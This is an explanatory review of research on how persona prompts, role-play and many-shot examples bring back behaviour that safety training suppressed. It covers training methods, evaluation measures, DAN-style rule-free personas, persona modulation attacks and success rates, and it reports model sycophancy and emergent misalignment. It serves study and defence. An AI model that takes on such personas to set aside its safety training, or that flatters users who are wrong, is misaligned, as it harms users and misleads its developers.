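# How persona prompts, role-play and many-shot context bring back behavior that safety training suppressed

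## How safety training works and what "suppressed" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation, one short piece at a time. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and to speak as a helpful, polite assistant. This safety training mostly works in ordinary use, but a user can sometimes undo its effect without changing the model, using only the prompt, which is the text the model receives. One way is to have the model play a different character. Another is to fill the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Both are kinds of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

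Researchers disagree about whether these prompts uncover behavior that was already in the model or teach it new behavior. The answer depends on what safety training did to the model.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gives the model the opening of a document (a book, a news article, some code, a forum thread) and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A model that has been pretrained but not trained to act as an assistant is called a base model.

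The documents come from all sorts of authors, and to predict them well, a model has to be able to write like each of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story, the model needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. A persona is a character whose speech and behavior the model reproduces in this way. Because swindlers and bigots wrote some of the documents, the model's personas include swindlers and bigots.

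Pretraining doesn't favor a helpful answer over any other plausible text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, explains that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is all the later training that closes this gap. It gives the model a default character, the Assistant persona. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful behavior. Developers use three main methods.

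The simplest method of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. For harmful requests, the good response is a refusal to help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the training loss as a weighted sum, with weight α on refusing harmful requests and 1 − α on answering benign ones as usual. Raising α makes the model safer but somewhat less useful.

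Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model on scores instead of examples to imitate. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The assistant then writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the plain GPT-3 model, which had more than a hundred times as many. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, and in production they repeat the whole cycle as their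 data and safety policies change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on pairs of responses to the same request *x*, a preferred one *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one *y*<sub>l</sub>, and minimizes the average of the following loss, as Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, state it:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

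Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before DPO began, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The loss depends only on this relative change, so the preferred response can itself become less likely. In small models trained on synthetic data, Arora and colleagues saw DPO lower the probability of the favored kind of text along with the rest. For safety, the preferred response is typically a refusal. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), developers instructed a small model to refuse, then used its refusals as the preferred responses to teach it to refuse without the instruction.

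Current recipes use these methods in sequence. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, where many of the rewards come from checking the answer, such as whether a math solution is correct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the first two steps of that recipe, with 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO, most of them unrelated to safety. All of this training is small next to pretraining. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training.

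Those few days change behavior a great deal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Olmo 3 harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench at each stage of its training. The base model answered 39.0% of them unsafely. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 3.0%, then DPO raised it again, and the rate for the finished assistant was 3.9%. On a second test set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. So the later stages of post-training, which serve many purposes besides safety, can undo some of the first stage's safety gains.

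Refusal depends on the model classifying the request as harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that it therefore fails when a user hides a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking question. The paper proposes training on the safety of the output, so that the model helps as far as it safely can, whatever the user's apparent intent. The two approaches can coexist, and most jailbreak experiments concern refusal.

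### What a prompt can change

A deployed assistant usually receives more than the user's message. The developer, or a company building on the model, can put a system prompt before the conversation, with standing instructions about the assistant's purpose, how it should behave, and sometimes which character it should play. The system prompt, conversation and any attached documents must all fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. Olmo 3's window holds about 65,000 tokens. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) note in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the largest windows available grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. This growth made room for prompts with hundreds of examples.

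Examples in a prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a model shown several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, will supply the French. Each worked example is called a shot. A zero-shot prompt has none, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds. In-context learning is among the most useful abilities language models have, which makes it awkward to train away.

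### Two measures of harmful behavior

The obvious measure is the rate of harmful responses, meaning the share of a model's answers to a set of harmful requests that a judge (usually another model) labels harmful. This rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. Latif and colleagues define their unsafe rate relative to a particular judge, set of requests and system prompt, and they show how much it can change with the weights held fixed. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model raised its rate from 47.1% to 52.8%. Judges also make errors. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a many-shot prompt is full of harmful text, and that a confused model may echo some of it without answering the question. A judge that looks only for harmful content will count the echo as a successful attack.

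The second measure asks for no answer at all. The tester picks a harmful response in advance, reads off the probability *P* that the model gives to it, and reports −log *P*, the negative log-likelihood. A lower value means that the response is more likely. With *n* examples in the prompt, each a question *q* with its harmful answer *a*, Anil and colleagues average

$$-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)$$

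over many choices of the final question *q*\* and its harmful answer *a*\*. The advantage shows when harmful answers are rare. Take a yes/no question to which "yes" is the hostile answer, and suppose a tester draws 200 answers at each prompt length. The figures below are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "yes" | Expected "yes" answers in 200 | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
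| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9.2 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 10 | 3.0 |

The hostile answer becomes a hundred times more likely between the first row and the second, but the tester will almost certainly record 0% both times and may conclude that eight examples do nothing. The negative log-likelihood has already fallen by a third, which is an early sign of the result in the third row. Anil and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, and it also let them fit a power law to the effect of adding shots.

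This measure also has drawbacks. With free-form answers, it tracks one exact wording, which can stay improbable even when the model complies nearly every time in other words. Values are therefore comparable only across the same set of responses. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which not every company provides. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason.

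### Suppressed, removed or learned afresh

A drop in a model's harmful-response rate from 39% to 4% could mean that the behavior was suppressed or that it was removed. A suppressed behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but the model can still produce it without further training. If a behavior has been removed, the model no longer has what it needs to produce it, whatever the prompt. Revival is the return of a suppressed behavior because of what is in the prompt. A behavior can also appear because the prompt supplied what the model was missing, in which case the model has learned it afresh.

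Suppression, new learning and removal each call for different evidence. Suppression is the easiest to show, since it takes only one prompt that brings the behavior back without containing any of the relevant content. For example, a role-play prompt with no harmful material in it cannot have taught the model a harmful answer. Many-shot results are harder to interpret because several hundred harmful examples might have taught the model at least part of the answer. Evidence for new learning would be a model that never had the behavior picking it up from the same examples. No finite list of failed prompts can prove removal, because an untested prompt might still bring the behavior back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines the standard for removal as a model that behaves as if its developers had trained it from scratch without the data in question.

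The cleanest test of whether training hides knowledge or removes it comes from work on unlearning, a family of methods that try to delete knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applied unlearning to facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts carry no information about the test facts, any test fact that returned must have been in the weights throughout. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. The experiments used 2024 models, mainly Llama 3 8B, but the 2026 survey still classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression.

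Deeb and Roger designed the test this way because a simpler one, timing how fast a model relearns what it lost, has no reliable threshold. If a fact comes back after fifty training steps, it is unclear whether that is fast enough to show that the fact was still there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues had relied partly on speed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They concluded from small controlled models that fine-tuning usually lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a few steps of further training bring these abilities back into use. That conclusion has held up fairly well, but it rests on retraining, and a prompt changes no weights.

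In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code until it gave harmful replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut the rate of such replies from 29.5% to 3.83%, but retraining on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it again to 14.82%. With a newer method that trains the model to recover from half-finished bad answers, the rate stayed under 2% after retraining. So a low rate right after safety training was a poor guide to how long it would last. But because insecure code had created the behavior in the first place, the rebound may be the old behavior resurfacing or the model learning it again.

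The closest thing to removal so far is keeping the model from learning the material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, over ten times as many as the best post-training safeguards the team compared. But they could still use the information when it was given in the prompt. This is new learning, so filtering the training data gives no protection against a prompt that contains the missing knowledge.

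### Knowledge, willingness and disposition

"The behavior came back" can refer to knowledge, willingness or a disposition. Knowledge is the facts a model has, such as those about dangerous biology. Willingness is the tendency to use what it has when a user asks, and refusal training acts mainly on this. A disposition, such as hostility or contempt for the user, shows up even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. It takes no special knowledge, since any model trained on internet text can write an insult.

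O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for removing precise facts than for preventing toxicity or attempted compliance with harmful requests. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. Toxicity and attempted compliance don't require such facts, and another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, were still susceptible to prompts containing a few harmful examples. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it does not separate willingness from disposition very sharply. If it is right, developers can realistically aim to remove some knowledge, but removal is doubtful for the rest, which is most of what persona and many-shot prompts bring back.

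Developers decide whether to release a model largely based on tests. A tester would see a harmful-response rate near zero if the behavior were gone, but also if it were intact and unlikely under the test's prompts. In the second case, the result gives false assurance because the developer releases a model that can still produce the behavior, and a user may be the first to find a prompt that triggers it.

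## What persona and role-play prompts have been shown to do

Experiments on persona prompts have used three kinds of character. A rule-free persona is one that the prompt declares exempt from the model's restrictions. A hostile persona has bad traits, such as cruelty or contempt, but the prompt doesn't mention restrictions. A harmless persona has only a temperament or manner, such as enthusiasm or thoroughness. A rule-free persona amounts to an order to ignore safety training, so any harmful answers it produces show mainly that the model followed the order. If a harmless persona raises the rate of harmful answers, the change of character itself must be responsible, because the prompt mentions neither rules nor harm.

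### DAN and other rule-free characters

The best-known rule-free persona is DAN, short for "do anything now", which ChatGPT users shared on Reddit and Discord. The prompt told ChatGPT to become DAN and repeatedly stated that DAN didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which users had labeled 1,405 as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection is from January 8, 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Variants reached other forums within about a month and stopped spreading only after October. Most of the people involved were amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once.

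The team grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and gave each combination to six models five times. The table shows the share of questions that five of the models answered.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
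|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly 7B | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The figures in the first column are high because the policy covered topics such as political campaigning and legal advice, and the models mostly answered questions about these anyway. The contrast is much sharper for illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the most effective one.

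The Dolly row is the most useful for the question of suppression. Its developer, Databricks, had not trained it with human feedback to refuse, and the jailbreaks hardly changed its behavior. We would expect this if these prompts undo refusals rather than teach the model anything. But Dolly is only a rough control, because its score was already near the maximum without them and it differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. The averages also mix DAN with prompts that rely on other tricks, such as an imaginary developer mode, so they don't isolate the effect of a character.

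Google's Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity, rated only 0.01% of the answers to the DAN group of prompts as toxic, compared with more than 22% for a group of prompts that demanded profanity. A persona with no rules can restore a model's willingness to answer without making it hostile.

On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the same prompts fell to 10.3%. But the model answered as many questions as before (41.6%) when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt, and it refused even "what is 1 + 1" when the question came with one of the failed jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts. Rewording the prompts got around much of it, bringing the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% back up to as much as 85.7%. DAN's lower success rate is therefore poor evidence that the underlying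 behavior had gone.

### Bad people and famous people

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (March 2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues used the system prompt to assign 90 personas, including 69 historical figures, to GPT-3.5. They asked it for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other groups. The requests in the main analysis leaned negative, asking for something bad about the group, so an assistant behaving as intended would mostly decline. They reported the toxicity score of the worst of five answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

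| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |

This is a clear case of suppression, since "a bad person" contains no information about any country or religion. The same persona raised toxicity from 0.09 to 0.42 on a second task, continuing sentences from the web. Nobody asked for insults in that task, although about half of the sentence openings were already toxic.

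The rows for real people are harder to interpret. A faithful imitation of a dictator should be nasty, so a high score partly measures how well GPT-3.5 imitated the person. The "a normal person" persona is harmless, yet the model answered nearly three times as many of the negative requests with it as with no persona, while toxicity barely changed.

### Personas made to order

ChatGPT's users wrote their characters by hand, but Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts. They tested one request in each of 43 categories of harm, such as disinformation and sexism. For every request, GPT-4 proposed five personas likely to go along with it and wrote three prompts per persona. They sampled three answers to each prompt, which makes 45 answers per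 category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, they sampled 20 answers to each request without a persona, or 860 per model.

The targets were GPT-4 itself, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. The last two received the prompts exactly as GPT-4 had written them.

| Model | Harmful without persona | Harmful with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
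| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

One sentence in the paper's results section swaps the rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna. The figures above are from the paper's table, which matches the abstract and the remark that Vicuna was the least vulnerable of the three.

The paper's main result is a 185-fold increase for GPT-4. That ratio is very sensitive to small changes, because the baseline rate of 0.23% is only two of 860 answers, and a third such answer would have cut the ratio to about 120. The rise of 42 percentage points is much less sensitive.

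It is probably too low, because of the judge. GPT-4 also decided which answers were harmful, and the team checked it against 300 answers that they had labeled by hand. Its precision was 91%, meaning that 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of harmful answers it caught, was 76%. Solving for recall gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.76 \times 0.91}{1.82 - 0.76} \approx 0.65$$

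The judge therefore missed about a third of the harmful answers and raised few false alarms. If those error rates held for GPT-4's answers, the true rate would be about 42.48% × 0.91 / 0.65, or 59%. This estimate is rough because precision depends on how common harmful answers are in the sample. But the judge clearly undercounted harmful answers, so Shah and colleagues are right to call their figures a lower bound.

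The paper describes its requests as instructions that the model would decline by default, yet several of the printed examples are innocent questions, such as one about the roles of men and women in society. An ordinary assistant can answer that harmlessly. With the persona, the model gives a sexist speech instead, which the judge counts because it is harmful content related to the category. The categories with the highest rates across the three models, xenophobia (96.30%), disinformation (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%), fit this reading. For these, the experiment measures the return of a disposition more than the failure of refusals. Each persona was also tailored to its category, so the prompt may have supplied some of the views that the model expressed.

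The evidence that persona prompts bring out suppressed knowledge is weaker. When a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, GPT-4 gave detailed instructions for making illegal drugs and explosives. The model presumably already knew the chemistry, since a character description is unlikely to contain it. But the team presents these responses as examples and doesn't report a success rate.

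### Careless, hostile and kind characters in newer models

All the models discussed so far date from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training considerably since then. The closest recent study is *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, April 2026). The team wrote 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each system prompt described a personality in about 50 words. The team gave about 380 harmful requests to four open models, the newest from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to label the answers. These are the shares of answers it labeled unsafe for seven of the personas.

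| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced assistant | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Agreeable | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Narcissist | 35.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Psychopath | 27.6% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Calm authority | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |

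This is better evidence for suppression than anything from 2023, because the requests were plainly harmful and the prompts described only a temperament, with no mention of rules. Qwen3.5 27B went from 4.3% to 47.0% when the prompt made it careless. The careless persona is sloppy and impulsive but not hostile, and it had about as large an effect as the psychopath persona.

The calm authority persona is even more surprising. It is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism, yet it scored 43.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. The persona with the same two high traits and average neuroticism scored 6.8%, and low neuroticism alone scored 6.0%. Whatever the reason, a developer who judged these personas by how nice they sound would have approved the calm authority despite the danger.

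The effect appears across model families, and personas that were dangerous on one model tended to be dangerous on the others, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. The larger Qwen3.5 model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the smaller one, averaging 28.9% across the personas compared with 25.2%. Two 32-billion-parameter models that reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ, still gave unsafe answers to 21.5% and 23.3% of requests under persona prompts.

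Some of the trained caution survived, however. In cybersecurity and misinformation, 65 to 70% of the failing responses opened with a disclaimer and then complied. Adding five examples of the character chatting about everyday matters cut the average unsafe rate on Gemma 3 from 31.6% to 2.8%. Neutral examples with no persona had also made Llama 3.1 slightly safer. The everyday character examples made little difference on the Qwen3.5 models, and the larger model's rate fell only to 23.0%.

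Li and colleagues gave modest-sized open models extreme personalities and asked them one question at a time. Their results do not show how the largest closed models of 2026 respond to harmful requests under the same personas.

### When the Assistant shows through

In *Persona Non Grata*, models given hostile personas answered many harmful requests. Playing a character convincingly is a separate skill, and models are not very good at it. This suggests that a persona prompt does not simply replace the Assistant persona, since models would then make convincing villains.

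*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on playing 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model started from a score of 5 and deducted points for anything out of character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but decent people to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains, despite ranking near the top as a general chatbot. In one example, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 turned a scene between two scheming rulers into a shouting match.

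Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That's plausible, but the experiment included no base models, so it can't rule out that schemers are harder to write than heroes. The scores for single traits also don't fit the explanation neatly. Models lost more points on negative traits on average, but they lost slightly more on loyalty in moral paragons (3.43) than on cruelty in villains (3.33).

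Testing the same model with and without a character separates the character's influence from the model's more cleanly. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts, starting partway through the plot. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's action with the same model's choice when the prompt kept only the character's name, location and memories. A judge rated each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threat or deception.

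The model took on the personas, and in interviews during the story the characters scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. But the persona changed the outcome on fewer than one decision in five. On three in four, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. On about one in six, the model by default held back where the persona would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and most ended in a standoff.

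When the persona clearly called for crossing a line, however, the characters played by five of the six models crossed it about four times in five. So a model in character seems to keep the Assistant's reluctance in borderline cases and lose it when the role is explicit. Both studies concern what characters do inside a story, which doesn't by itself help anyone commit a real crime.

Models also drift back to the Assistant persona over time, at least in ordinary conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the comic boss Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and tested them with inserted questions at ten points. At the start, the models in character complied with more harmful requests than the same models without a persona. They also refused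 more harmless ones, so the persona had made them worse at telling the two apart. As the conversation went on, they slipped out of character and refused more of the harmful requests, until their behavior was close to that of the models without a persona.

The persona faded fastest when the user asked for practical things, such as recipes and travel plans. The user made no effort to maintain the persona in these conversations, so the result doesn't cover users who do. Still, a persona's effect on safety measured in the first round may overstate its effect in the fiftieth.

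### Harmless personas

Companies often give their assistants harmless personas, such as a cheerful one for a shop or a careful one for a bank. If these personas also weakened safety training, the problem would affect people who weren't trying to jailbreak anything.

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a side effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They compared seven conditions: no persona, one persona for each Big Five trait, and a skeptic who questions every claim. They also included two other baselines, and ran all nine setups 20 times on each of five tasks with each of two models, for a total of 1,800 runs. In the sycophancy task, a user confidently asserted something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed.

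| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed | Amazon Nova Lite agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Open | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

The paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an example of a strongly aligned model and Nova Lite as an example of a weakly aligned one. It concludes that a well-trained model has an "alignment floor", a level of good behavior that persona prompts don't change, and that rich customization is safe on such a model.

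The data are too thin for that. Each cell holds 20 answers, so 15% is three answers, and a persona that raised the true rate to 25% could easily have gone unnoticed. The individual effects on Nova Lite are also uncertain. The largest, the skeptic's, went from six answers to one, which gives the reported *p*-value of 0.046 in a one-sided test but 0.09 in a two-sided test. The team puts more weight on the fact that all five ordinary personas raised sycophancy on Nova Lite, and calculates a 3.1% probability of that happening by chance. But this calculation treats the five comparisons as independent when they share a single control group, and a control rate that was low by chance would make all five personas look worse.

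Comparing two models also can't show that alignment strength makes the difference, because Claude and Nova Lite differ in size, data and much else. The results are still a reasonable hint that harmless personas affect some models more than others. The experiment included no harmful requests or hostile personas, so it doesn't contradict the results on Qwen3.5. The team leaves open whether the floor extends to other kinds of safety.

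The skeptic result suggests that a persona can also strengthen trained behavior. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a larger test, in which a safety-monitoring persona raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. In one example, Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 7B agreed to play a rule-free character much like DAN, but refused when it already had the safety persona. Personas can evidently raise or lower refusal rates, although 29.1% of the attacks still succeeded with the safety persona in place.

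### Whether post-training shrinks persona effects

One simple picture of suppression is that post-training turns all personas down, as if with a volume knob, and a strong enough prompt turns them up again. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested something close to this on seven open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, each in its base version and its trained version. They asked questions with two possible answers, A and B, and changed one attribute of the persona at a time, from a list of 57 that included age, religion and tolerance for risk. The effect of changing an attribute from value *v* to value *v*′ on question *q* is the change in the log odds of A:

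$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, v)}{p(B \mid q, v)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid q, v')}{p(B \mid q, v')}$$

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a base model picks A 60% of the time when prompted as a risk-taker and 40% of the time when prompted as a cautious person. The effect of the prompt, measured as the difference in log-odds, is about 0.81. If the effect is 1.62 after post-training, it has doubled, so the attribute has a gain of 2. Under the volume-knob picture, post-training should shrink the effect of every attribute by the same factor, so they should all have the same gain, below 1.

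Post-training does not consistently weaken persona effects. Their average size afterward ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times their size in the base model. The change also varied by attribute and task. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning enlarged the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Direct preference optimization changed the effects more uniformly. Predicting the new effects by multiplying all the old ones by a single number left 22 to 31% of the error from assuming no change, compared with 63 to 97% for supervised fine-tuning.

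To check whether the unevenness was more than noise, the team fitted a separate gain to each combination and predicted the answers to 45 new questions. Separate gains predicted better than a single gain by a statistically reliable margin in two of the seven models, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was small even in Olmo 3, where the typical error in log odds fell from 1.05 to 1.01. The gains also transferred poorly between models. In 40 of 42 attempts, using another model's pattern of gains and adjusting only its overall strength gave worse predictions than a single gain.

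The effects may have grown because the models became more confident in all their answers, which would produce larger log odds for every persona even if the models paid no more attention to the character. But a general rise in confidence would scale every attribute alike, so it can't explain why the growth was uneven. Under either explanation, post-training did not generally make these models unresponsive to personas. It may well have made them better at adopting a described persona, which would help both companies that want a brand voice and users attempting a jailbreak. The questions covered opinions, decisions and social judgments but included no harmful requests, so whether hostile personas gain strength in the same way is still untested.

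## Why a change of character changes the model's behavior

Researchers explain the effect of persona prompts in three main ways. Some think the model infers who is speaking and continues as that character. Others think the rest of what the model learned overrides its safety training, or that safety training doesn't cover the situation in the prompt. Others point out that safety training mostly changes how a reply opens, so a persona that makes the reply open differently can bypass it.

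Suppose a user asks an assistant to play a rude shopkeeper, then asks whether a jacket comes in a larger size. The assistant would normally offer to check. In character, it replies that if the size isn't on the rack, the shop doesn't have it. Post-training had made rudeness to the user unlikely, and the role-play prompt brought it back.

### Simulating a speaker

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer Janus published an essay titled "Simulators". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had expected AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that language models such as GPT are none of these and compared them to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person with plans but have no plans themselves. Likewise, a language model can produce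 text by speakers with opposite aims without having either aim itself.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to chatbots. It describes dialogue as role-play, but warns that the word suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. A chatbot is more like an improviser. At each point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model maintains a distribution over them. In symbols, with *c* standing for a character,

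$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant persona gives a rude answer 1% of the time and a rude shopkeeper persona does so 90% of the time. If an ordinary prompt gives the shopkeeper a weight of 0.001 and the Assistant the rest, the chance of a rude answer is about 1%. If a role-play request raises the shopkeeper's weight to 0.95, the chance is about 86%. The request changes the weights but not how often each character is rude. This weighted average is an idealization of what a model computes.

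The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues adds an account of post-training. In this account, the characters a model learns in pretraining include many possible Assistants. Each post-training example is evidence about which of these the Assistant is, and raises the weight of those that would have given that response. Post-training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so a prompt can shift it again. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a later version of the idea, in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with whatever values those fragments contain.

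The best evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is how models generalize from their training. Models trained to use archaic bird names started answering other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. The training data didn't include that claim, but the kind of person who would use those names might believe it. The account explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code can become broadly harmful, in the same way, since someone who adds security holes to code unasked is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly harmful, even though it learned to write essentially the same code. Assistants also make mistakes that suggest a human speaker, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". Studies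 of models' internals add some support. For instance, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant.

Most of this evidence consists of explanations made after the results were known. If training on insecure code had left the model harmless, that could have been explained too, by saying that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss, but predictions made before the experiment would be more convincing than either result.

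Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. They gave it an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a math problem and a harmful task, with heads for the math problem. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. A model that only simulates characters should treat the user's coin as fair, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant character.

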